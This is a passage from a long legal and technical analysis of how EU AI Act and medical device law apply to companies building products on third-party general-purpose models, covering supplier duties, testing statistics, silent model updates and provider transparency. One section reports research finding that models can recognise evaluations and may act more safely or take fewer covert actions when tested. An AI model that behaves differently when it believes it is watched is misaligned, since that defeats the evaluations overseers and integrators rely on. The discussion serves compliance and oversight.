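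An integrator can also become a model provider without doing any training. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, and a boiler company builds the model into a boiler sold there, the Commission regards the boiler company as the model's provider. The company would then have to document how the model was trained and publish a summary of the training data, even though it did not train the model and might never have seen the data. A boiler company should check the model's terms for this exclusion first, because it is worse for an integrator than the opt-out in Article 25(2), under which the integrator loses help but takes on no extra duties.

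### When one group makes both the model and the system

A company that builds its own model into its own system has both sets of duties, but it can ask its engineers how the model fails. If the model company and an independent firm each sell a program that sorts job applications, and both programs run on that company's model, the law requires the same of both. But the model company has the full evaluation results, while the independent firm has only what its supplier agreed to share.

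The two firms also have different supervisors. A national authority supervises the independent firm. Under Article 75(1), as amended in 2026, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider or corporate group developed both. A model company therefore cannot move its application business to national supervision by putting it in a subsidiary.

This arrangement has the advantage that one office can examine the model and the system together. A national authority that suspects a problem with such a system can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. If a high-risk system of this kind needs an outside assessment before sale, as some biometric systems do, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and delegates the work to a notified body, which the provider pays.

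None of this applies to AI systems related to products covered by Annex I. If a model company bought a boiler manufacturer, the national authority would still supervise the AI in the boilers and the Commission would still supervise the model. Exceptions also cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The legislature kept these systems with authorities that know the sector, but this splits the evidence between two supervisors.

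### Proposals for dividing the duties

Teichmann argues that duties should follow four principles: control over the AI, the ability to foresee harm, benefit and capability. Companies that train models would be responsible for transparency and safety upstream, while companies that adapt or use them would be responsible for the risks of the particular application. Much of the Act already fits this scheme. For example, a hospital must organise human oversight because only the hospital can assign someone to be present. Open-source developers have lighter duties partly because they no longer control what others do with the model.

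The principles can point to different companies. In the boiler case, the model company controls the model's behaviour and probably has far more money and expertise for testing. The boiler company controls the valves, decides what the model may do and can better foresee the effects of an error. Both profit from the sale. Someone who stresses capability would give more of the testing to the model company, while someone who stresses foreseeability would leave it with the boiler company.

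The principles work better when applied to individual tasks than to whole companies. Only the model company knows when it will replace a model, so it should have to give notice. It can also measure general error rates. The boiler company should decide how many errors the boiler can tolerate and build in a cut-off in case the model exceeds that limit. Article 25(4) permits this division but leaves the two companies to agree on it in writing, and the company with more control usually has more bargaining power too.

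Another proposal divides the duties by time. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) accepts that giving one company, such as the system's provider, primary responsibility before sale is useful because it avoids duplicated compliance work. For the period after sale, it calls for stronger cooperation and information-sharing among everyone in the chain. It also argues that the law should not favour one way of organising the chain over another without a clear justification. By that measure, the Act falls short in the market for recruitment software, where the in-house seller has information that its independent competitor must negotiate for.

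The case for sharing after sale is strong, because failures then appear in places that no single company can observe. A boiler company sees its own boilers, while the model company may hear from dozens of manufacturers. But if every company has the duty, each may leave it to the others, and suppliers with thousands of customers could be overwhelmed by vague requests. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems by requiring a model company that learns of a fault that could affect safety to tell every high-risk customer it can identify. At present, if the same model misread temperatures in a dozen other products, the boiler company could count on a warning only if its agreement with the supplier required one.

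## What the integrator must test and what it cannot see

Even with a good supplier agreement, a boiler company has to test its own product. Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the boiler's purpose. The Act also requires consistent performance, but *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, notes that the Act does not specify how often a system must give the same answer to a repeated question. This omission matters much more for a language model than for a valve, because a language model can answer differently each time.

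### What different kinds of access allow

Most integrators reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their product send text to the provider's servers and get text back. They can record every answer, but they cannot inspect the model's weights, its training data or the filters around it. A company that downloads an open model can examine the calculations inside it and knows that nobody else will change its copy. Neither an API nor a download includes the provider's own test results and training records.

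Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on the design of a recruitment system in which another company's model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps draw up a shortlist. They turned Articles 9 to 15 into questions that the system's developer should be able to answer.

A developer can answer some of these questions by experiment. For example, it can feed in CVs whose contents it knows and count the mistakes, or change only an applicant's name and see whether the score changes. If it does, the developer cannot find out whether the cause is the training data or something the provider did later. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps can keep developers from collecting the evidence they need, and that employers then struggle to oversee the system. Downloading the model would only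 partly help, because even an open model's workings are hard to interpret.

| Requirement | What an integrator can produce through an API | What the model provider can supply | What is generally missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management, Article 9 | An analysis of what each wrong output would do in the product | Known limitations and failure modes | A complete list of the ways the model can fail |
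| Data governance, Article 10 | Test data that resemble the product's real users | Type, origin and preparation of the training data | The overlap between training data and published tests |
| Accuracy, Article 15 | Error rates in the finished product | Benchmark results | A way to convert a benchmark score into the product's error rate |
| Robustness, Article 15 | Results on reworded, noisy or misleading inputs | Version names and notice of updates | Proof that the model in use is the one the provider evaluated |
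| Cybersecurity, Article 15 | Attempted attacks, and limits on what the model's output can trigger | Protection of the weights and servers | Proof that training left no hidden behaviour |

An integrator has the least evidence to show on data governance. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, but only the testing data have to meet them if the developer used no techniques that involve training a model. A boiler company that connects to a finished model can argue that it did no training. An authority could answer that somebody trained the model, and that lawmakers wrote the exception for software that does not learn. The company's reading is more practical, since it cannot check data it has never seen, but the wording allows both readings.

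The Act gives no metric or threshold for robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that one test would not suit everyone, because a developer must first decide which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and against which disturbance. The paper compares two systems that look for disease in medical images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it with six kinds of deliberately altered image. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Passing either test would be little evidence that a system could pass the other. For the boiler's control panel, the disturbances might be a strong dialect, a noisy basement or a guest who tries to trick it.

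The integrator has more control over cybersecurity, because it decides what the model's output can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls for limits on an AI agent's powers to sit outside the language model, so that an assistant that only needs to read email cannot send or delete it. A boiler's controller can likewise reject any setting outside a safe range, whatever the model outputs. The integrator can test that controller thoroughly without knowing anything about the model.

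### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the boiler company decides that its control panel may misread no more than one request in 1,000. It tests n requests and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that the test has not ruled out. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

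With 300 clean cases, the upper bound is therefore 1 in 100. The company needs about 3,000 clean cases to lower it to 1 in 1,000. A toy company that wanted its ride-on car to overlook at most one wall in 100,000 would need about 300,000.

A single error in the 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the company would need about 4,750 cases with only one error to show 1 in 1,000. Even a good product can fall short. A panel that misreads one request in 10,000 has a tenth of the permitted error rate, yet it has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases. The company should fix the number of cases in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps testing until the result looks good.

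The cases must also resemble real use. Rewording thirty questions a hundred times each does not produce 3,000 independent cases, because the model may get every version of a question wrong for the same reason.

Even a proven misreading rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If 10,000 households each make five requests a day, that rate produces 50 misread requests daily. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a cold bath, but not if a misread request can affect combustion. In that case, the company would do better to restrict what the model can control than to run more tests.

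The bound applies only to the version that the company tested. If the supplier changes the model, the company may need another 3,000 cases.

### Why a benchmark score does not settle a product's risk

An integrator also has to know the prevalence of the problem its product looks for. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a dangerous condition, and the hospital uses a triage tool to flag patients who may have it. The tool detects 95% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who do not (its specificity).

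Of 10,000 patients, 200 have the condition, and the tool flags 190 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. In total it flags 680 patients, of whom 190, or about 28%, have the condition.

If the model's developer had tested it on a benchmark in which half the patients had the condition, 95% of its alarms would have been right. In a clinic where only 0.5% of patients had it, about 9% would be. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The tool is right about 95% of the hospital's patients, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of them. For 80% of its alarms at the hospital to be right, without missing more patients, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

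Whether 28% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a nurse takes a second look, finding 190 patients may justify 490 unnecessary checks. If an alarm led directly to a risky treatment, it would not justify treating 490 patients unnecessarily. The model provider does not know what the staff do next or how many of the hospital's patients are ill, and its test figures may not hold for patients unlike those in its data.

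### What fine-tuning can undo

An integrator that fine-tunes a model may also lose safeguards that the provider built in and tested. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research since 2023 in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. A boiler company's service records could easily contain that many examples.

*SafeTune* (2026) compared 16 fine-tuned models with their originals on seven benchmarks of how often a model refuses harmful requests. Each fine-tuned model had a single round of training on harmless data. Fifteen of the 16 refused less often than their originals, by up to 64.5 percentage points. The drop varied with both the model and the subject of the training data, so a company cannot predict it from the subject alone.

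Medical models vary just as much. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which covers ten categories of high-risk medical question, the original Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time. UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned version, did so 61.2% of the time, and another medical version did so 4.8% of the time.

UltraMedical did much better in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models as controllers of a robot that attends to patients. Its fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other medical model families became less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and with the judge that scores the answers. Fine-tuned models sometimes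 give incoherent answers to safety questions, which automated judges cannot score reliably.

Most of these studies measure whether a model gives harmful help, so they don't show that fine-tuning makes a boiler dangerous. But they give the boiler company a good reason to test its fine-tuned version itself, because the provider tested the model before that fine-tuning.

### When the model changes after the test

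*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that a regulated product may need reassessment after the model's supplier updates the model, even if the product's own code stays the same.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several measurements of changes in model behaviour over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

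Some differences are due to chance. When Chen's team asked the same version the same questions again, its answers changed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude models, a database function written by one model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, but a single failure could be ordinary variation.

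Its comparison of versions is more useful. Some versions added explanations when the researchers asked only for code, and one wrote in the wrong programming language. A boiler controller built to read a number may stop working if it receives a sentence, even if the new model is better overall.

A dated version name should prevent unannounced changes, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent failure. Researchers used GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents and measured how strongly it influenced the agents' preferences. In May 2026, the influence averaged 1.176 on their scale over eight runs. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated model name, it was zero in all eight runs. The researchers infer that the model was updated without notice. This is only one case, and an outsider cannot rule out a change elsewhere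 in the provider's service, though that would be just as bad for an integrator.

The boiler company would save money if it could retest only the requests that an update was likely to affect. However, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no indicator that reliably identifies the cases that get worse.

### What providers disclose

Better documentation would save integrators some of this work. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model providers on what they disclose after release. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names a fixed version that it evaluated and that customers can use, and it does so only in part. None of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model served through the API is the one in the published evaluation. One researcher did the scoring from public sources, and a co-author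 audited the evidence.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers a wider range of information, gave 13 companies an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's summary, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

The lower average is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the team replaced or changed 91 of its 100 indicators. Some companies no longer disclose information they used to, which is better evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. A customer that fine-tunes a model needs that figure to calculate whether it has become a model provider.

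Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. An integrator therefore cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had seen the test material in training. Companies often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations. The index predates the Commission's enforcement powers and measures only public disclosure, so a paying customer may learn more. For open models, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for developers that includes whether they tested for a loss of safety after changing a model.

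### Models that recognise a test

A test is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 records. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

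The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test, not whether doing so changes their behaviour. There is some evidence that it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites a finding that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, so a test could make a product look safer than it is.

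Estimates of how often models notice they are being tested depend on the method. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of models' internal activity, which showed signs of this recognition in about 26% of the problems in a common programming test but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for written remarks about being tested and found extremely few. It treats that count as a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

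For the boiler company, a model recognising that it is being tested is probably a smaller problem than silent updates. A model that lacks the ability to read temperatures correctly will also misread them in a test. Recognition matters more for behaviour that the model can vary, such as whether it follows the company's safety instructions when a customer presses it to ignore them. The company can make its tests harder to recognise by running them through the finished boiler and using real customers' requests, with their consent. It can do this more easily than the model provider, which has neither the boiler nor its customers.

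### A self-certification exercise

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed and improved a system that recognises emotions in faces. It controls an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Using a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, they examined reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions of trustworthiness the catalogue covers.

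The original software for recognising emotions in faces was no longer maintained, so researchers rebuilt it. The rebuilt version chose the right one of four emotions 53.88% of the time, but its confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The original documentation reported accuracy but did not show how low the confidence was. The researchers then enlarged the network, added training images and labelled the faces by gender, race and age group.

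The improved version reached 68.19% accuracy, above the 60% target, and 78.7% confidence, but its accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61%. The researchers could not find more training images for that age group and accepted the gap because older people were not the installation's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but the same network would be unacceptable in a care home.

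The improved version had higher accuracy, but the two versions were tested on different images, so their scores are not directly comparable. The assessment also counted the higher confidence as a gain, but if 78.7% is the average confidence over all the test images, the improved version's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten points.

The exercise could not show that the system complies with the AI Act, as Autischer and colleagues acknowledge. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, the researchers did not examine four of its six dimensions, and they were judging their own work.

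They also had far more access than most integrators. Their network was small, did one job and belonged to them. A company using a language model through an API could have found the poor results for older people in the same way. But it could not have retrained the model from scratch, so it would have had to restrict the product's use, add a safeguard or find another supplier. It might also never have learned of the low confidence, because an API may return only the answer.

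### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to lock the product to one version of the model. Five of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study say in their documentation that customers can do this. It stops the provider from replacing the model under the same name, but not necessarily from changing the filters, hidden instructions and routing around it, so Abraham and Bucknall want providers to disclose those changes as well.

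Providers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, though Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. A boiler may run for fifteen years, so its manufacturer has to plan to replace the model several times. Without a fixed version, the amount of testing could grow quickly. DeepSeek's API served ten successive releases under one unchanged model name in nineteen months, and testing 3,000 cases on each would have meant 30,000 tests.

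Replicate, a company that hosts models, already offers a stronger form of version control. It labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check later that the version is identical to the one it tested. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can be just as certain, but it has to pay for the computers and deal with security flaws itself.

When an update is unavoidable, *RADE* (2026) recommends testing the new version on a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. The permanent set shows how often the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If 45 of 3,000 requests have a different outcome, the rate of change is 1.5%, and engineers know which 45 to inspect. This measure misses changes within an answer, such as recommending 80°C instead of 60°C, so the company also has to check the content.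 The fresh set is necessary because once a company has adjusted its product until every old case passes, those cases are no longer independent evidence.

Manufacturers could also share tests. Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository, run by the European standards bodies, where companies could find and suggest methods and benchmarks for their kind of product. But model providers can train on published tests, which raises scores without any gain in safety. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. That would be difficult for a harmonised standard, because the public, including anyone who trains models, would have a right to read any test cases it prescribed.

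Some integrators would benefit more than others from deeper access to the model. Researchers have found signs inside an open Llama model that it recognizes when it is being tested, but few boiler companies employ anyone who could repeat that work. They would gain more from the performance figures and change notices that Schnurr wants in supplier agreements, especially if the provider reported error rates by type of mistake. The provider would have to give up some secrecy and use some staff time to supply them.

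The trusted third party that Schnurr proposes for the most sensitive material could report to many integrators, which would spread the cost, but it would have to be independent. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that adding documentation to a process the provider controls does not necessarily amount to independent verification.

Contracts can also limit testing. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, mostly through clauses against building competing products. A boiler company doesn't compete with model providers, but Cohere's terms rule out use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", which could cover a customer comparing suppliers. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith, possibly on condition that their purpose is non-commercial. That condition would probably exclude a boiler company or the laboratory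 it hires, though a university could publish its results without fear of losing access.

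## Medical devices built on general-purpose models

Medical device companies were building on third-party operating systems and databases long before language models existed. A device company must show that its whole product is safe, including the parts it buys in. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), places almost no duties on a company that only supplies a general-purpose component. The sector instead has standards for handling software whose development the device company never saw.

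### When software is a medical device

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. It need not act on the patient's body. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a program that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses can be a device, but one that only stores or transmits records is not.

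A language model sold for general use is therefore not normally a device, but a diagnostic tool that another company builds on it is. *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, by the Austrian law firm DORDA, argues that a chatbot that analyses symptoms or suggests diagnoses is a device however its maker markets it, and that a "no medical advice" disclaimer gives no protection. That may go too far, because the MDR takes the intended purpose from the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation, and an authority has to find a medical purpose in at least one of these. But a disclaimer would do little to help a company that also advertises its chatbot for checking symptoms.

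Note-taking software is harder to classify. A program that turns a consultation into a written record seems to be record-keeping, but if it also picks out the findings that matter, doctors may base treatment on its selection. Blatti examines such tools in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices* and notes a shift from general-purpose models to medical ones such as MedGemma. A provider that markets its model for medicine comes closer to giving it a medical purpose, though a starting point for developers is still different from a finished tool for doctors.

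### Rule 11 and the notified body

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 of its Annex VIII covers software. Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is class IIa or IIb, and all other software is class I.

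Manufacturers can assess most class I devices themselves. For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system. It also examines the technical documentation for a sample of class IIa and IIb devices and for every class III device. Most diagnostic software is in class IIa or above, so a notified body assesses it.

The toy company with the ride-on car can avoid a notified body by applying enough standards, but the MDR offers no such option. Instead, the presumption of conformity applies during the notified body's assessment. Under Annex IX, if a company's quality system satisfies a cited standard, the notified body must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless the body can substantiate a reason not to.

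The notified body audits the device manufacturer at least once a year, and at least once every five years it does so without notice. EU lawmakers tightened these checks after a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The unannounced audits can extend to suppliers "where appropriate", but a small device company that bought access to a language model on standard online terms can hardly promise its auditor entry to the model company's offices.

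### How the standards treat bought-in software

The Commission has cited the sector's two main management standards under the MDR, EN ISO 13485 on quality management and EN ISO 14971 on risk management, both in editions amended in 2021 (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025, *Navigating the EU AI Act*).

Under ISO 14971, the company describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm. It then decides which risks it must reduce, reduces them, checks that the measures work, and judges the remaining risk as a whole. To reduce a risk, it has to try safer design first, then protective measures, and rely on warnings last. After sale, it updates the analysis with experience from use. Like the draft of EN 18286, the standard lets the company set the acceptable level of risk, although the MDR requires risks to be as low as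 possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the MDR calls for "backward-walking logic", in which the company starts with the intended users, the new hazards and the different uses, and reasons back to the options for the particular task. This approach suits integrators well, because they know who will read a language model's output long before they know how the model produced it.

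ISO 13485 requires a device company to choose suppliers by criteria that reflect the risk of the device, and to verify what it buys. Where applicable, the company must have a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether the purchased product meets its specification. If the company learns of a change, it must work out whether the change affects the device. The draft of EN 18286 is weaker, since it only recommends telling suppliers what the company expects to hear about. But ISO 13485 applies only to the device company, so a model company can refuse to promise notice without breaking device law.

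A third standard, IEC 62304, covers the software life cycle. Its category of "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, includes generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records. A licensed language model fits the first description.

To use such software, a company must record each item's name, maker and exact version. For all but the lowest-risk software, it must also specify what the item has to do and how well, and check the maker's published list of known faults for any that could lead to harm. It needs a procedure for handling updates and software that the maker stops supporting. When grading the software's risk, the company must assume that the software will fail, because there is no accepted way to calculate the probability of a software fault.

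The last rule suits language models better than the others do. An ordinary database has a numbered list of bugs and a version number that fixes its behaviour. A language model's behaviour can apparently change while its version name stays the same, and nobody can list all the questions it gets wrong. If the model runs on its provider's servers, it is also debatable whether the company has bought a software component or a service. Annex I of the MDR requires software to ensure "repeatability", which is difficult with a model that may answer the same question differently each time.

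### Arguing from the state of the art

The Commission cited IEC 62304 under the old medical devices directive but had not cited it under the MDR by late 2025, so a company that follows the standard may have no presumption of conformity to rely on. Annex I of the MDR still requires companies to develop software according to the state of the art, including a managed life cycle and verification. Companies must list in their file the standard or other solution they applied for each requirement, so they list IEC 62304 and argue that it represents the state of the art.

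This argument usually works because the standard is so widely used. In practice, a company that ignored it would have to explain to its notified body why its own method was as good. The legal position is the same as for the boiler company that devises its own accuracy tests, but medical device manufacturers and their assessors already agree on what counts as good evidence.

There is much less established practice to agree on for language models, and the nearest concerns simpler AI. Zanon Diaz and colleagues studied systems that inspect high-risk devices in the factory, where manufacturers must validate software before use and again after any change. The paper considers only models that stay fixed once in use, because models that keep learning fall outside current best practice. It gives typical targets of 95% confidence that inspections are right 99% of the time. A company can use this practice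 to argue for freezing its language model, provided its supplier offers a version that will not change.

### The file for one triage tool

Suppose a company builds the triage tool from the earlier example on a licensed language model. The tool reads a nurse's notes and flags emergency patients who may have a dangerous condition. A strict reading of Rule 11 could put it in class III, because a patient it misses might die. Under official guidance on software, the class also depends on how directly the output determines care, so class IIb is more likely for a tool that helps staff decide whom to see first.

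| Item in the file | Who supplies it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and risk class | Device company | The model's licence may forbid the planned use |
| Name, maker and version of the model | Model company | The version name may not guarantee unchanged behaviour |
| What the model must do, and how well | Device company | The model company has not promised to achieve it |
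| Known faults | Model company | Mostly general limitations, seldom errors on clinical notes |
| Description of the training data | Model company | Too broad to show whether patients like the hospital's are represented |
| Risk analysis | Device company | Cannot cover every way the model might fail |
| Agreement on changes | Both companies | Standard terms may not promise advance notice |
| Software tests | Device company | Apply to the version tested |
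| Clinical evaluation | Device company, with hospitals | Applies to the version studied |
| Monitoring after sale | Device company, with hospitals | Faults in other products on the same model may never reach the company |

The company can make up for much of what is missing by assuming the model will fail and designing for that. For example, a simple rule separate from the model could flag any patient with very low blood pressure, and a nurse could still see every patient within a set time.

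These precautions make a bad model less dangerous, but they don't make it useful. The MDR also requires a clinical evaluation, in which the company must show that the tool achieves its intended benefit. A tool that misses most of the patients it should flag has not achieved that benefit, even if the nurse catches them. A study of another product built on the same model would help only if the company had sufficient access to the data and could show that the two devices were equivalent.

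Model updates cause the most trouble. The notified body must approve any change to the device that could affect its safety or performance. If the model company replaces the model without notice, hospitals could be using an unapproved device without the device company knowing. The device company therefore needs a fixed version of the model, and enough warning before that version is retired to test a replacement and have it approved. Device companies are used to long transition periods. When the Commission adopted new device standards, including one on label symbols, it gave manufacturers five years to adapt, according to RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*.

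Few medical technology companies can dictate terms to the providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, about 90% of them small or medium-sized.

### Devices already on the market

Prof. Valmed, a German product for doctors, shows that a device based on a language model can pass an outside assessment. A notified body certified it in class IIb, and VDE (2025), a German engineering association, called it the first AI tool for clinical decision support to reach that class in the EU. VDE is not neutral, because its experts worked with the company on the approval.

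heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* describes a model that searches a database of validated medical sources and gives answers with references. This is a sensible way to control a model that nobody can fully inspect, because the company chooses the sources and a doctor can look them up. However, an answer may not follow from its reference, and a busy doctor may not check. The certificate means that a notified body accepted the company's evidence. Outsiders have less information, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices.

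TORTUS, a British product, uses a language model to transcribe consultations and extract clinically relevant information, and its maker has declared it a class I device without involving a notified body, according to the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK regulator. UK device law still follows the older EU directives, which lack Rule 11. In the EU, a similar product's class would depend on whether its maker intended doctors to use the extracted information for diagnosis or treatment.

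### How the AI Act adds to the assessment

An AI tool that is itself a medical device meets the first condition for high-risk status under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Its MDR class determines whether it meets the second. According to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities, AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk (MDCG (2025)). Ordinary class I devices and devices that a hospital makes for its own use are not. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a licensed model may therefore have no outside assessor under either law.

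The triage tool is high-risk because of its use as well as its class, since Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients. Under the amended Article 43(3), such a product follows the assessment procedure of its product law, which in this case means a notified body. The start date is less clear. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI systems under device law, but the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, with no exception for those that are also devices. The company would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

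As with other Section A products, a joint assessment covers both laws. The company can also add the AI Act's quality management requirements to its existing ISO 13485 system. The European Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of rules without duplicating work.

BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), from the German device industry, describes the AI Act's obligations as duplicative and calls for the MDR to take precedence. The two laws do overlap on risk and quality management, but they overlap less on training data, event logs and bias, which the MDR covers in less detail. Recital 37 of the European Union's amending regulation similarly describes the AI Act as covering risks specific to AI and complementing product law.

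### Who is qualified to assess generative AI

A joint assessment needs a notified body qualified in both medical devices and AI. According to Timelex's *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices*, a company whose usual notified body lacks the AI qualification may need separate assessments, with duplicated audits and higher costs. The EU had designated 51 notified bodies for medical devices by October 2025, according to MedTech Dive. To keep assessing high-risk AI, these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

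The new Annex XIV divides AI designations by code. For the triage tool, a notified body would need AIP 0111, which covers medical devices, and AIH 0301, which covers "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". A body that has assessed conventional X-ray image analysis software for years does not automatically qualify, because that experience falls under a different code. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both AIH 0301 and AIH 0401, so a cautious notified body would apply for both.

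Under the amended Act, a notified body can apply once for both designations, but only if the product law provides for a combined procedure. One AI designation then covers every Section A law under which the body is already designated.

A late decision on an application may do less damage than the 18-month limit in Recital 18 implies, because Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying and does not end the power to assess AI. A recital cannot override an article, so a body that applied on time has a good argument that it can continue assessing AI while it waits for a decision. A device company might still prefer not to rely on that argument for its certificate.

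The capacity of notified bodies is also a concern. In a letter to the health ministry, *AI Act und MDR/IVDR* (September 2025), the German electrical industry association ZVEI raised the designation of notified bodies for medical devices. Six months later, BVMed reported that authorities and authorised bodies were still missing. New rules on quotations and deadlines will also press these bodies to work faster. Morgan Lewis expects manufacturers to welcome the rules but reports that notified bodies doubt they have the resources to comply.

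### What Article 2(13) could remove

Under Article 2(13), the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to limit AI Act duties that device law already matches. It may limit those in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If all three institutions use their full time, device companies may not know their final duties until early 2028.

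Risk and quality management are the obvious requirements to limit, because the MDR already covers both in detail. The Commission could also limit Article 25, but that would be a mistake for products built on general-purpose models. Article 25 requires a written agreement from the model company, and the MDR does not. Someone looking only at the device company's duties could miss this difference and call the two laws equivalent, because the MDR already requires the company to control its suppliers. If the Commission treated the laws as equivalent on this point, the device company would have the same burden of proof but a weaker claim to the evidence.

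### The proposal to move devices to Section B

A larger change is under negotiation. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed to revise the MDR and the parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood. According to the Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, the proposal aims to reduce the effort, cost and duration of conformity assessment while keeping the current level of patient safety. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of Germany's statutory health insurers, counts changes to more than three quarters of the MDR's articles.

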